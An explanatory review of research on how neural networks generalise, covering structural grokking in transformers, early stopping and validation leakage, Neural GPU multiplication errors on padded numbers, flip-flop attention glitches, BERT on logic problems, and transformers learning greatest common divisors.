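### Question formation after 300,000 steps

Two papers had concluded from question formation and similar tasks that transformers do not learn sentence structure unless they first train on large amounts of text. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained three-layer transformers for up to 100 epochs with early stopping. On in-distribution questions, these networks got at least 95% of whole sentences right. On the generalisation set, the median first-word accuracy over ten runs was 0.03%, and almost all answers followed the word-order rule.

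Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) found similar results in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. Their one-layer transformers scored 95% in distribution but 7% on first words in the generalisation set. Networks pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text scored between 59% and 99% on the same English questions.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) challenged this conclusion in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers from scratch for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each depth. The tasks included question formation and tense inflection, in which the model puts a sentence such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The sentence-structure rule gives "smiles", which agrees with "zebra", but agreement with the nearest noun, "peacocks", would give "smile".

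They compared accuracy at the point where early stopping on in-distribution validation accuracy would have ended training with accuracy at the end. For the best depth, they report the averages over ten seeds only as upper bounds:

| Task | At the early-stopping point | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | below 40% | below 90% |
| Tense inflection | below 50% | below 80% |

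Elsewhere, the paper reports a mean of 80% after longer training, with several seeds generalising almost perfectly. It calls the late rise "structural grokking". Unlike in the division run, validation accuracy was already high before the rise, and the network moved from one rule that fitted the training data to another.

Longer training did not help every network. Murty and colleagues counted a run as successful if its generalisation accuracy passed 80% at some point. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did at the shallowest and deepest. At the most successful depth, the networks' internal computation most closely resembled a tree that combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences. This resemblance was a better guide than the size of the weights, which did not predict the best depth because the weights grew in all the networks.

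### How much early stopping explains

Murty and colleagues attribute the earlier failures mainly to early stopping, and partly to networks that were too shallow or too deep. Their own runs compare the same networks at two points in training, so they are good evidence that early stopping can hide later learning. They are weaker evidence about why the networks in the earlier papers failed, because those networks differed from Murty and colleagues' in several ways.

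One difference is what the networks learned to predict. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the earlier failures came from sequence-to-sequence training, where the loss covers only the words of the answer. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, where the network predicts every word, including those of the original statement, from the words before it. For the pair "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, sequence-to-sequence training computes the loss on 10 symbols and language modelling on 21.

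Ahuja and colleagues compared five such training objectives on five datasets, and only language modelling consistently led to the sentence-structure rule. Petty and Frank's networks might still have learned the word-order rule if they had been trained for longer on the same objective. Mueller and colleagues also report that their networks trained from scratch stayed at or near 0% whole-sentence accuracy on the generalisation set throughout training.

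The training data can also prevent generalisation, even in long training runs. Qin and colleagues varied the statements that networks had to copy. When these included no sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", no network learned the sentence-structure rule within 300,000 steps, across 50 random seeds. When all the copied statements were of this kind, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The training questions were the same in both cases, and in-distribution accuracy was 100% in every run.

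### Seeds that disagree

A single run is weak evidence of what a network can learn on this task. Qin and colleagues found that accuracy on the generalisation set could swing up and down throughout training, while in-distribution accuracy stayed flat. They measured these swings with total variation, the average change in accuracy between successive checkpoints:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the number of checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, a run of 300,000 steps has 150. A steady climb from 0% to 100% gives an average change of about 0.7 points, whereas a run that alternates between 20% and 80% has an average of 60. Total variation therefore separates late but steady learning from instability.

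On question formation, stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, so each had settled on either the word-order rule or the sentence-structure rule. When about 10% of the copied statements favoured the word-order rule and the rest favoured the sentence-structure rule, stable runs with different seeds ended at opposite extremes. An average over such seeds may not match the result of any single network. Unstable runs ended anywhere between 0% and 100%.

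The variety of the training sentences also affected stability. When the copied statements had fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, training was stable, but the networks applied the sentence-structure rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, networks reliably settled on the general rule.

Competition between the two rules may explain the swings. Ahuja and colleagues removed some of a network's attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) and found one subnetwork that followed the word-order rule and another that followed the sentence-structure rule. Both subnetworks persisted throughout training, even when the complete network mostly followed one rule.

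Instability also makes the success counts of Murty and colleagues harder to interpret, since a run that passes 80% once and then falls back would count as a success. Similarly, early stopping on generalisation accuracy may select a brief peak in an unstable run.

### Choosing networks on harder examples

Researchers disagree about whether to use out-of-distribution examples for validation. Csordás and colleagues argue that datasets should include an out-of-distribution validation set, because in-distribution accuracy cannot distinguish a COGS network that scores 62% on the generalisation set from one that scores 80%. Without such a set, researchers have to choose settings blindly or look at the test examples.

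CFQ does have a harder validation set, but according to Csordás and colleagues, its creators argue that researchers should tune their networks only on in-distribution examples. The design of the dataset suggests why. Keysers and colleagues split CFQ so that the training and test questions use the same elements in different combinations. Training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". They measure the difference between the two sets of combinations as

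divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of combination k in the training and test sets. The small exponent on pₖ means that it matters much more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often. If two combinations have shares of 90% and 10% in training and the reverse in the test, the divergence is only 0.15. If the second never occurs in training, it rises to 0.87. The hardest CFQ splits have a divergence of about 0.7.

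This kind of benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles combinations that were not in its training data. If researchers choose the network's settings by testing it on a sample of those combinations, the test score partly reflects that choice. Different settings might be best for another kind of novelty, and the score would not show this.

The amount of information that leaks from the validation set depends on how often researchers use it. Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints can reveal at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, far too little to encode the answers to thousands of examples. Repeatedly tuning the network's design and training settings reveals more.

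The COGS results involved some of this leakage. COGS has no validation set for its generalisation examples, so Csordás and colleagues compared settings on the test examples, and their 81% may be somewhat too high. The 65% is better evidence about early stopping, because switching off the stopping rule was the only change needed to get it.

They suggest two compromises. One is to make the test set harder than the validation set, for example with even longer sequences, so that tuning too closely to the validation set would lower the test score. The other is to develop a method on some datasets and test it on others that pose the same kind of problem.

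Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) also separated easy and hard examples in their work on language-model agents, *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. They found that the official held-out tasks in two simulated environments were too similar to the training tasks. They trained agents on easy groups of tasks, held out hard groups, and divided the validation and test sets in the same way.

Researchers can avoid the leak by fixing the length of training in advance, but they then risk keeping a network that has got worse. On PCFG, Csordás and colleagues saw some networks with relative positions suddenly drop to 0% accuracy and never recover. Saving the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy protects against such a collapse only if in-distribution accuracy falls too. On COGS, many checkpoints tie at 100% in-distribution accuracy, and a rule that counts only strict improvements keeps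 the first of them, from before most of the generalisation. Keeping the last one instead would avoid this without using any out-of-distribution examples.

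## Neural GPU multiplication: perfect scores on random inputs and errors on regular ones

Even a perfect score on out-of-distribution examples can mislead, because those examples may differ from the training data in only one way. The Neural GPU trained on short binary numbers and then multiplied random numbers 100 times as long without an error. Larger versions later multiplied random 100-digit decimal numbers almost perfectly, but one of them got 2 × 2 wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it.

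### Long multiplication from short examples

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced the Neural GPU in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. Its state is a grid of cells, four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. The two numbers to multiply start in the first column, one binary digit per cell. At each step, the network updates all the cells at once, and each cell's new values depend only on nearby cells. The network runs for n steps on an input of n symbols, then produces one symbol of the answer from each cell in the first column. Every step uses the same weights, about 30,000 of them, so the network can process numbers of any length.

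Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on numbers of up to 20 bits, with about 10,000 random examples for each length. Training moved on to longer numbers only once the network got most of the shorter ones right. They compared it with two recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what came before. The table shows the share of answers with every bit correct.

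| Task | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with a stack | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | – | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | – | 0% |

"Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms" reports no errors on any input tested, and concludes that the network learned a multiplication algorithm that generalised perfectly, at least as far as could be tested. The result rules out memorisation, since no training example was longer than 20 bits and the product of two 2,000-bit numbers can have 4,000 bits, all of which had to be right.

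Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 networks with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few worked without error on 2,000-bit numbers. Many more worked at 40 or 200 bits. Testing on long numbers therefore revealed differences between networks that testing on short ones did not, but the long numbers were still random.

### Errors on padded numbers and long carries

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) extended the method to decimal numbers in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. They used larger networks and trained them on binary numbers, then base 4, then base 10. They then tested trained networks on random inputs and on inputs with a regular structure:

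| Task | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal multiplication | Random 100-digit numbers | under 1% |
| Decimal multiplication | Single digits, each with 99 zeros in front | 38 of the 100 pairs, in one network |
| Decimal multiplication | Numbers whose product is 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1 | much more often than on random numbers (no rate given) |
| Decimal addition | Long carries | most networks unreliable after about 6 digits |
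| Binary addition | Long carries | typically fails after about 20 bits |

The network could multiply 2 by 2 without the extra zeros, but with them, its answer had a block of stray digits, mostly 3s, where there should have been only zeros. It also failed on padded versions of 2 × 1, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4, but got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right. Networks with different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks would remove these errors. Averaging would not fix the errors on long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

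To study carries, Price and colleagues trained 1,121 decimal addition networks that differed only in their random seed, and measured the carry length at which each began to get more than half the sums wrong. That length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for almost all the rest, with a maximum of 112. They estimated that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts. A power law fitted to the shares of networks that reached 33 digits (5%) and 52 digits (1%) gives about 3.5 million attempts, which is still far too many to be practical.

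Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem either. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the networks usually learned to carry across 20 digits but not 30. They followed something close to the rule, but only over a limited distance, rather than relying on a crude statistical feature of the inputs as some shortcuts do.

### Why random tests missed the errors

Long carries are rare in random sums. A carry into a column of two decimal digits continues only if the digits add up to exactly 9, a 1 in 10 chance. In binary, the chance is 1 in 2. Price and colleagues point out that random training and test examples will therefore not reveal a failure to carry across more than about 20 bits.

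The chance for a whole sum also depends on how many columns can start a carry. In a random decimal sum, 45% of columns do so by themselves. In a 100-digit sum, a carry that passes through eight further columns can start in any of 92 places, so its probability is about

92 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷,

or one sum in 2.4 million. A network that got every such sum wrong would probably still score 100% on 10,000 random sums. By the same method, a carry that passes through 20 columns occurs in about one random 2,000-bit binary sum in 2,100. A few hundred tests at that length would probably include none.

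A perfect score on random tests does limit the error rate, but only for random inputs. If a network's true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent tests is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, with sample sizes above 30. With no errors in 10,000 tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, about one error in 3,300 inputs.

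The padded numbers hardly affect the error rate on random inputs. A random string of 100 decimal digits starts with 99 zeros with probability 10⁻⁹⁹. Both numbers in a multiplication start this way with probability 10⁻¹⁹⁸, so 10,000 random tests would contain 10⁻¹⁹⁴ such pairs on average. A network that failed only on the 100 padded pairs would have an error rate of 10⁻¹⁹⁸ on random inputs.

Drawing the inputs differently would expose these errors, which no realistic number of extra random tests would find. If researchers choose each number's length at random from 1 to 100 digits and then pad it with zeros, both numbers will have a single digit in one test out of 10,000 on average. Testing all 100 padded single-digit pairs is better still, because it gives the exact error rate for this kind of input.

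### Remembering the last bit written

Transformers can have the same problem on a task that requires remembering only one bit. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied this task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. The input is a string of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instructions are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read). The bit after r must equal the bit after the most recent w. In "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0", the last bit is 0 because the only write stored 0.

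The main transformer had six layers and 19 million weights. It trained on strings of 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". Transformers of this kind made no errors on 1,000 new, similar strings containing 26,508 reads, except in a few runs that had not finished learning. If the reads were independent, the 3/n bound on the error rate would be about 0.011%, or one error in 8,800 reads.

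Liu and colleagues then changed the share of "ignore" instructions to about 98% in sparse strings and 10% in dense ones. The transformers made occasional errors on both kinds. The error rate varied widely between random seeds, and even between checkpoints of the same run.

Any sparse or dense string could also occur in the training data, but some would be extremely rare there. In the training data, there is a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, that none of the 100 instructions before a string's final read is a write. In sparse strings, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. But the rarity of such long gaps in training cannot explain the errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually close to the read.

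A small LSTM with 133,000 weights, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors on either kind of string in any of 100 runs. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 3% of such runs would fail these tests. Liu and colleagues caution that recurrent networks might still fail over extremely long gaps.

They trained more than 10,000 transformers to look for a remedy:

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
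| Training on a mixture that includes sparse and dense strings | by far the largest reduction; no errors found in 6 of 25 runs |
| More training data or more steps | fewer errors on sparse strings, but more on dense ones |
| Randomly removing half of the embedding values during training | about 100 times fewer errors on sparse strings |
| Penalising attention spread over many positions | about 10 times fewer errors, but sometimes confident attention to the wrong write |

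Training on the mixture worked best, but it also put the sparse and dense strings in the training distribution. The improved scores therefore don't show that the network can handle other unusual strings. Price and colleagues had the same difficulty with carries, where training on harder examples helped only up to the length of those examples.

Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can represent the task, so the errors came from the solution the model learned in training. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) offers the theoretical explanation that ordinary attention with fixed numerical precision cannot locate the most recent write. It suggests that position encodings that favour recent symbols, such as ALiBi, may help. But Liu and colleagues had already tested ALiBi and other fixed encodings, which helped on dense strings but showed no clear benefit on sparse ones.

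### Testing regular inputs separately

Some recent studies test rare inputs directly. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses a test set with at least 500 sums for each maximum carry length. If a model makes no errors on 500 sums, the bound on its error rate for that carry length is 0.6%. Models that wrote the answer starting from the last digit were nearly perfect at every carry length, while those that wrote it in the usual order were only 80% accurate when a carry ran through all 20 digits.

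Researchers cannot always guess which inputs will be hard. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests three versions of a language model on several kinds of addition problem. They scored 96.8–100% on sums with a carry through every digit, but only 65.6–73.8% on sums that looked likely to produce a long carry and did not. A test set with only long carries would have missed their main weakness.

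Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) report separate scores for random and regular inputs in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. Their networks work through a sum on a grid, reading a symbol, writing one and moving to another square at each step. The training data were complete records of an expert program's moves, which contain far more information than the questions and answers given to the Neural GPU. For binary addition, 25 records with numbers of up to three digits were enough.

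The random test used ten pairs of numbers of a given length. The regular test added every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 1111 + 0000. All nine training runs of their own network design passed the random test at 5,000 binary digits, but only five also passed the regular one. They also followed several networks during training, including three on binary addition. A simple recurrent network passed both tests at 5,000 digits when they first evaluated it, after 100,000 updates. The other two, one of their own design and one GRU (another standard recurrent network), passed the random test first:

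| Network | Training updates | Longest random sums passed | Longest regular sums passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own design | 200,000 | 5,000 digits | 2,630 digits |
| Own design | 300,000 | 1,258 digits | 1,062 digits |
| Own design | 400,000 | 5,000 digits | 5,000 digits |
| GRU | 500,000 | 5,000 digits | 526 digits |
| GRU | 900,000 | 5,000 digits | 5,000 digits |

Both tests had a limit of 5,000 digits. A researcher who stopped training the GRU at its first perfect score on random inputs would have kept a network that failed on much shorter sums with regular inputs.

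These tests could still miss errors. A network that fails on a quarter of random pairs has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The repeated-digit pairs also contain none of the long carries that the Neural GPU failed on. Such a carry needs one column to start it and others that only pass it on, but all the columns in these pairs are identical.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports a network that succeeds more reliably across seeds than the Neural GPU did. The network has 321 weights and, like the Neural GPU, updates cells from their neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers with 100% accuracy, and all ten seeds succeeded. If the test numbers are random, however, this score, like Kaiser and Sutskever's, does not rule out errors on regular inputs.

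### Proof instead of longer tests

No general method can determine how long test inputs must be to guarantee that two programs of the kind Papazov and colleagues study always behave alike. They proved this with a pair of programs that both simulate some third program for as many steps as the input has symbols. The pair behave identically unless the input is long enough for the third program to stop, so they agree on every input only if it never stops. A method for calculating a sufficient test length would therefore make it possible to decide whether any given program ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

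Researchers can still prove that a particular program is correct. Papazov and colleagues extracted small step-by-step programs from their trained networks by grouping similar internal states or by picking the most probable transition from each state. They then used the language model GPT-6 Astra to generate proofs that the extracted programs add and multiply numbers of any length correctly.

The proofs apply to the networks only if their internal states match those of the extracted programs for inputs of any length. Papazov and colleagues support this assumption with a finite number of tests.

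## Logical deduction and greatest common divisors: high test accuracy without the rule

The Neural GPU failed on inputs that random tests almost never contain, but a high test score can also hide failures on whole classes of ordinary inputs. BERT, a language model, solved 95.5% of six-step logic problems from the same generator as its training data, but only 57.3% of those from a different generator. Another transformer found the greatest common divisor of 85% of random pairs of numbers, but of the numbers from 1 to 100, it could give only 13 as answers.

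### Two generators for the same logic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on SimpleLogic, a set of deduction problems in simple English, each with facts, rules and a query. Suppose the facts are that Alice is smart and cautious, and the rules are "if smart, then kind" and "if kind and tall, then proud". The query "Alice is kind" is true because she is smart. "Alice is proud" counts as false because nothing proves that she is tall.

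The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and they take at most six steps. Drawing evenly from all possible problems would give a narrow sample, since over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two generators:

- **Rule-priority (RP)** draws facts and rules at random, then works out which adjectives they prove.
- **Label-priority (LP)** first decides at random which adjectives will be true, then draws facts and rules that agree with that choice.

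Either generator can produce any problem in the set, and the correct procedure is the same for both. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each, spread evenly over the number of steps, and trained a separate network on each collection. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| Steps | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP |
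|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither network had learned to reason. The evidence is stronger for the network trained on LP problems, which got only 53% of two-step RP problems right. The network trained on RP problems was still 96% accurate on three-step LP problems, so it may have followed the rules correctly for a few steps and relied on something else for longer proofs.

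Training on both generators together did not solve the problem. The resulting network was 95.6% accurate on six-step problems from the mixture, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the LP generator slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs.

### BERT can represent the correct procedure

Lack of capacity did not cause these failures. The correct procedure, forward chaining, starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions have all been proved, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can do this for any SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps.

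Their proof constructs the weights. The first layer rewrites each rule as three conditions and a conclusion, filling any empty places with conditions that are always true. Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Attention looks up whether each condition has been proved, and returns a number between 0.8 and 1 if it has and between 0 and 0.2 if it has not. If s is the sum of a rule's three numbers, the layer then calculates

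conclusion = 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

Three proved conditions give a sum of at least 2.4, so the conclusion is set to 1, which means proved. If one condition is missing, the sum is at most 2.2 and the conclusion is set to 0. Zhang and colleagues built this network to be the same size as the BERT they had trained, and it solved every problem of up to ten steps.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Van den Broeck gave a transformer weights that solved a logic task exactly. Further training on examples of the task could destroy that solution.

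### Clues in the number of rules

Zhang and colleagues attribute BERT's failure to statistical features, which are simple properties of a problem that help predict its answer. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more adjectives provable but never fewer, so queries are more often true in problems with many rules. In the RP data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

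Removing such a feature by discarding surplus examples is expensive. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, about 170 were false. Keeping those and an equal number of true ones leaves only 339. In general, if a share q of the problems is true and q is above one half, keeping the original number of problems requires generating

1 / (2(1 − q))

times as many. Features in combination predict the answer better than they do separately, so the cost rises quickly:

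| Problems with | Share true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and an average length of 2.65–2.75 adjectives per fact or rule | 97.5% | 20 times |
| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers only for problems with up to 80 rules, for which they generated ten times the usual amount of data. They then compared networks trained on the original and the balanced RP data. The results for six-step problems were:

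| Trained on | Original RP | Balanced RP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RP | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced RP | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

BERT's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this can only mean it used the number of rules. But the network trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on these problems, so they are probably harder as well. The other 4.6 points are better evidence that BERT used the number of rules. Balancing also improved accuracy on LP problems by 11 points, but left a 29-point gap between the original RP and LP problems. Other features may explain that gap, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

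They also conclude that removing many features together is computationally infeasible. This is true if it is done by discarding examples, but another method needs less computation. *To See the Unseen* (2026) generates facts and rules much as RP does, then picks a true adjective as the query half the time and a false one otherwise. If a problem has both true and false adjectives, its answer is therefore equally likely to be true or false, whatever its facts and rules. The number of rules, the number of facts and their average length no longer help to predict the answer, even in combination. Features that involve the query can still help, such as the number of rules that have it as their conclusion.

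György and colleagues chose queries in the same way when they trained a ten-layer transformer on RP problems. The network scored 100% on RP problems and 99.9% on LP problems when it learned to write out each step of forward chaining, but did much worse on both when it had to answer directly. These problems were smaller than those of Zhang and colleagues, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 rules. Even so, the result suggests that the difficulty of learning to reason from data depends heavily on whether the training examples include the reasoning steps.

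A network can learn a procedure that also works on problems longer than those it was trained on. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trains a transformer on chains that take at most four steps to follow. The network solves every test problem, including some that take up to 11 steps, by moving along the chain one link at a time.

### Greatest common divisors from the last digits

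The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find it for random pairs of numbers up to a million. The networks read and wrote numbers as digits. Every epoch used new pairs, and because there are 10¹² possible pairs, very few test pairs could have appeared in training.

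The base-10 network was right on 84.7% of random pairs. It gave almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor the same answer, and that answer was correct only if the divisor was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 multiplied by 1, 5 or 25. For any other divisor, it gave the largest of these products that divided both inputs. For example, a network following this pattern would answer 2 for 84 and 126, whose greatest common divisor is 42.

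The last digit of a decimal number determines whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits determine whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. Divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on all the digits.

This limited ability is enough for a high score because small divisors are so common. For large random numbers, the probability that the greatest common divisor is k is

P(k) = 6 / (π²k²).

A network that handles every divisor made only of 2s and 5s is therefore right with probability

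(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + …)

= (6/π²) × (4/3) × (25/24) ≈ 84.4%.

Stopping at 16 and 25, as this network did, lowers the figure by only about 0.1 points. The reported 84.7% is slightly higher, but it is the best of six experiments, and most of Charton's base-10 networks of other sizes scored between 84.2% and 84.5%. Charton's appendix gives a theoretical value of 88.6% for base 10 because it combines the two primes incorrectly.

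The same calculation predicts the accuracy in other bases, where different divisors are easy to read from the last digits. The calculation uses only the prime factors of the base.

| Base | Prime factors | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Correct divisors from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 997 | 997 | 60.8% | 61.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 81.1% | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 13 |
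| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 38 |

The base-997 network shows that the baseline for chance here is 61%, the accuracy of always answering 1, rather than the 1% expected from guessing at random among 100 answers.

With more training, some networks did learn other primes. In base 1000, the training loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs, or 30 million new examples. Accuracy on pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 then rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193. This resembles grokking, but Charton points out that the network could not have overfitted first, because it trained on new pairs throughout.

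### Test sets balanced by answer

Charton exposed the limit with a second test set that contained about 1,000 pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. If A(k) is the accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is k, the two test sets measure

random pairs: Σ P(k) × A(k),

balanced set: (1/100) Σ A(k).

Among random pairs, 61% have a greatest common divisor of 1, 1.2% have 7, and 0.006% have 97. In the balanced set, each of these divisors accounts for 1% of pairs, so the base-10 network scores about 13%.

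The choice of test set can also reverse the ranking of two networks. Charton trained one base-10 network on more small input numbers than usual, and it got 97.6% of random pairs and 48 divisors right. A second network was trained on more small numbers and also on more pairs with large greatest common divisors. It got 65 divisors right but only 94.3% of random pairs.

A balanced score can hide failures too. When Charton made all divisors equally common in training, a base-10 network's accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in one epoch, while the number of correct divisors stayed at 14. The network gave the same answer to all pairs whose greatest common divisor had no factor of 2 or 5, such as 1, 3 or 7. That answer was 1 in one epoch and mostly 11 or 19 in the next. Any single answer could be right for at most one divisor in the group, but only answering 1 gave high accuracy on random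 pairs.

In base 1000, a network trained in this way eventually got 95 of the 100 divisors right by Charton's count. But it was only 43% accurate when the correct answer was 1, 74% when it was 2 and 85% when it was 3. Even with no other errors, it would have got only about 60% of random pairs right, slightly fewer than a network that always answers 1 would.

For number pairs like those tested, the results are good evidence for Charton's claim that most of these networks' answers follow a few simple rules. The tests included very few small numbers, so they provide little evidence about pairs such as 6 and 9. Charton also claimed that the networks learned a sieve, which separates multiples of one prime after another. That claim needed evidence from inside the networks, because different internal procedures can give the same answers, as the clock and pizza algorithms do.

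### Parallel solutions for step-by-step machines

A network does not have to follow a task's usual procedure to be correct on every input. The group behind the flip-flop experiments had earlier studied finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states. Each input symbol σₜ changes the state according to a rule δ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

For parity, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and each new 1 flips it. Applying this rule one symbol at a time takes 100 steps for 100 symbols, far more than the number of layers in a typical transformer.

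Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can get exactly the same result in fewer steps. Each symbol stands for a change of state, and a network can combine neighbouring changes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 100 symbols, this takes seven rounds. Parity needs only one layer, which counts the 1s and looks up whether the count is odd or even.

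Liu and colleagues call such exact solutions "shortcuts" because they save steps. In the more common sense, a shortcut is a procedure that works on the tested distribution without being the rule. For parity, a small change separates the two:

| Procedure | Random sequences of 40 symbols | Any sequence of 40 symbols | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the state at every 1 | correct | correct | correct |
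| Count the 1s, with the right parity stored for every count from 0 to 40 | correct | correct | can fail |
| Count the 1s, with the right parity stored only for common counts | almost always correct | can fail | can fail |

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs with enough layers had over 99% accuracy on new random sequences of 100 symbols. Memorisation cannot explain this, since training used at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences.

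The best runs were not typical. On parity, the best eight-layer run reached 99.7% accuracy, but the median was 84.9%. The scores also count each of the 100 states in a sequence separately, so a network with 99.9% accuracy would get every state right in only about 90% of sequences if its errors were independent.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with sequences of 40 random bits, then tested them on sequences with different shares of 1s. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half. If 90% of the bits are 1s, a sequence contains 36 of them on average, but only about one training sequence in 11 million has 36 or more. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM stayed at 100% in both tests. So did a transformer that wrote down the state after every symbol and had attention that favoured recent symbols, although this method loses the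 speed of a parallel solution.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the failing transformers count the 1s and have not learned the parity of rare counts. The results fit this explanation, but accuracy was worse for low counts than for high ones, which rarity alone does not explain. They propose that the networks also link each count to a position, because low counts mostly occur early in training sequences. Randomly shifting the positions during training did improve accuracy on low counts. To establish that the networks count, Liu and colleagues would also have needed to find the count inside the networks. Their proofs show that exact parallel solutions exist but do not show that training finds them, and they do not claim that the trained networks match their constructions.

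### Is accuracy on the tested distribution enough?

Test accuracy measures success only on the distribution the test samples. BERT's 95.5% is a good estimate of its accuracy on further six-step RP problems, and the base-10 network's 84.7% is a good estimate of its accuracy on further random pairs. These estimates are enough for a user whose inputs come from the same source, but they don't support the claim that a network has learned to reason. Zhang and colleagues say earlier researchers had made that claim on similar evidence.

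The reply also requires knowing which inputs a network will receive. György and colleagues argue that developers usually do not know this for general tasks such as deduction, so they should aim for exact learning, meaning correct answers on every valid input. They show that training on random examples can be a poor way to achieve this. Suppose a network has to learn either whether one 20-bit number is greater than another, or whether it is greater than or equal to it. The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in a million. By their theorem, when one of these two rules is the correct one, any learner with fewer than about 524,000 random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of picking the wrong rule. A test on 10,000 random pairs would include an equal pair only about 1% of the time.

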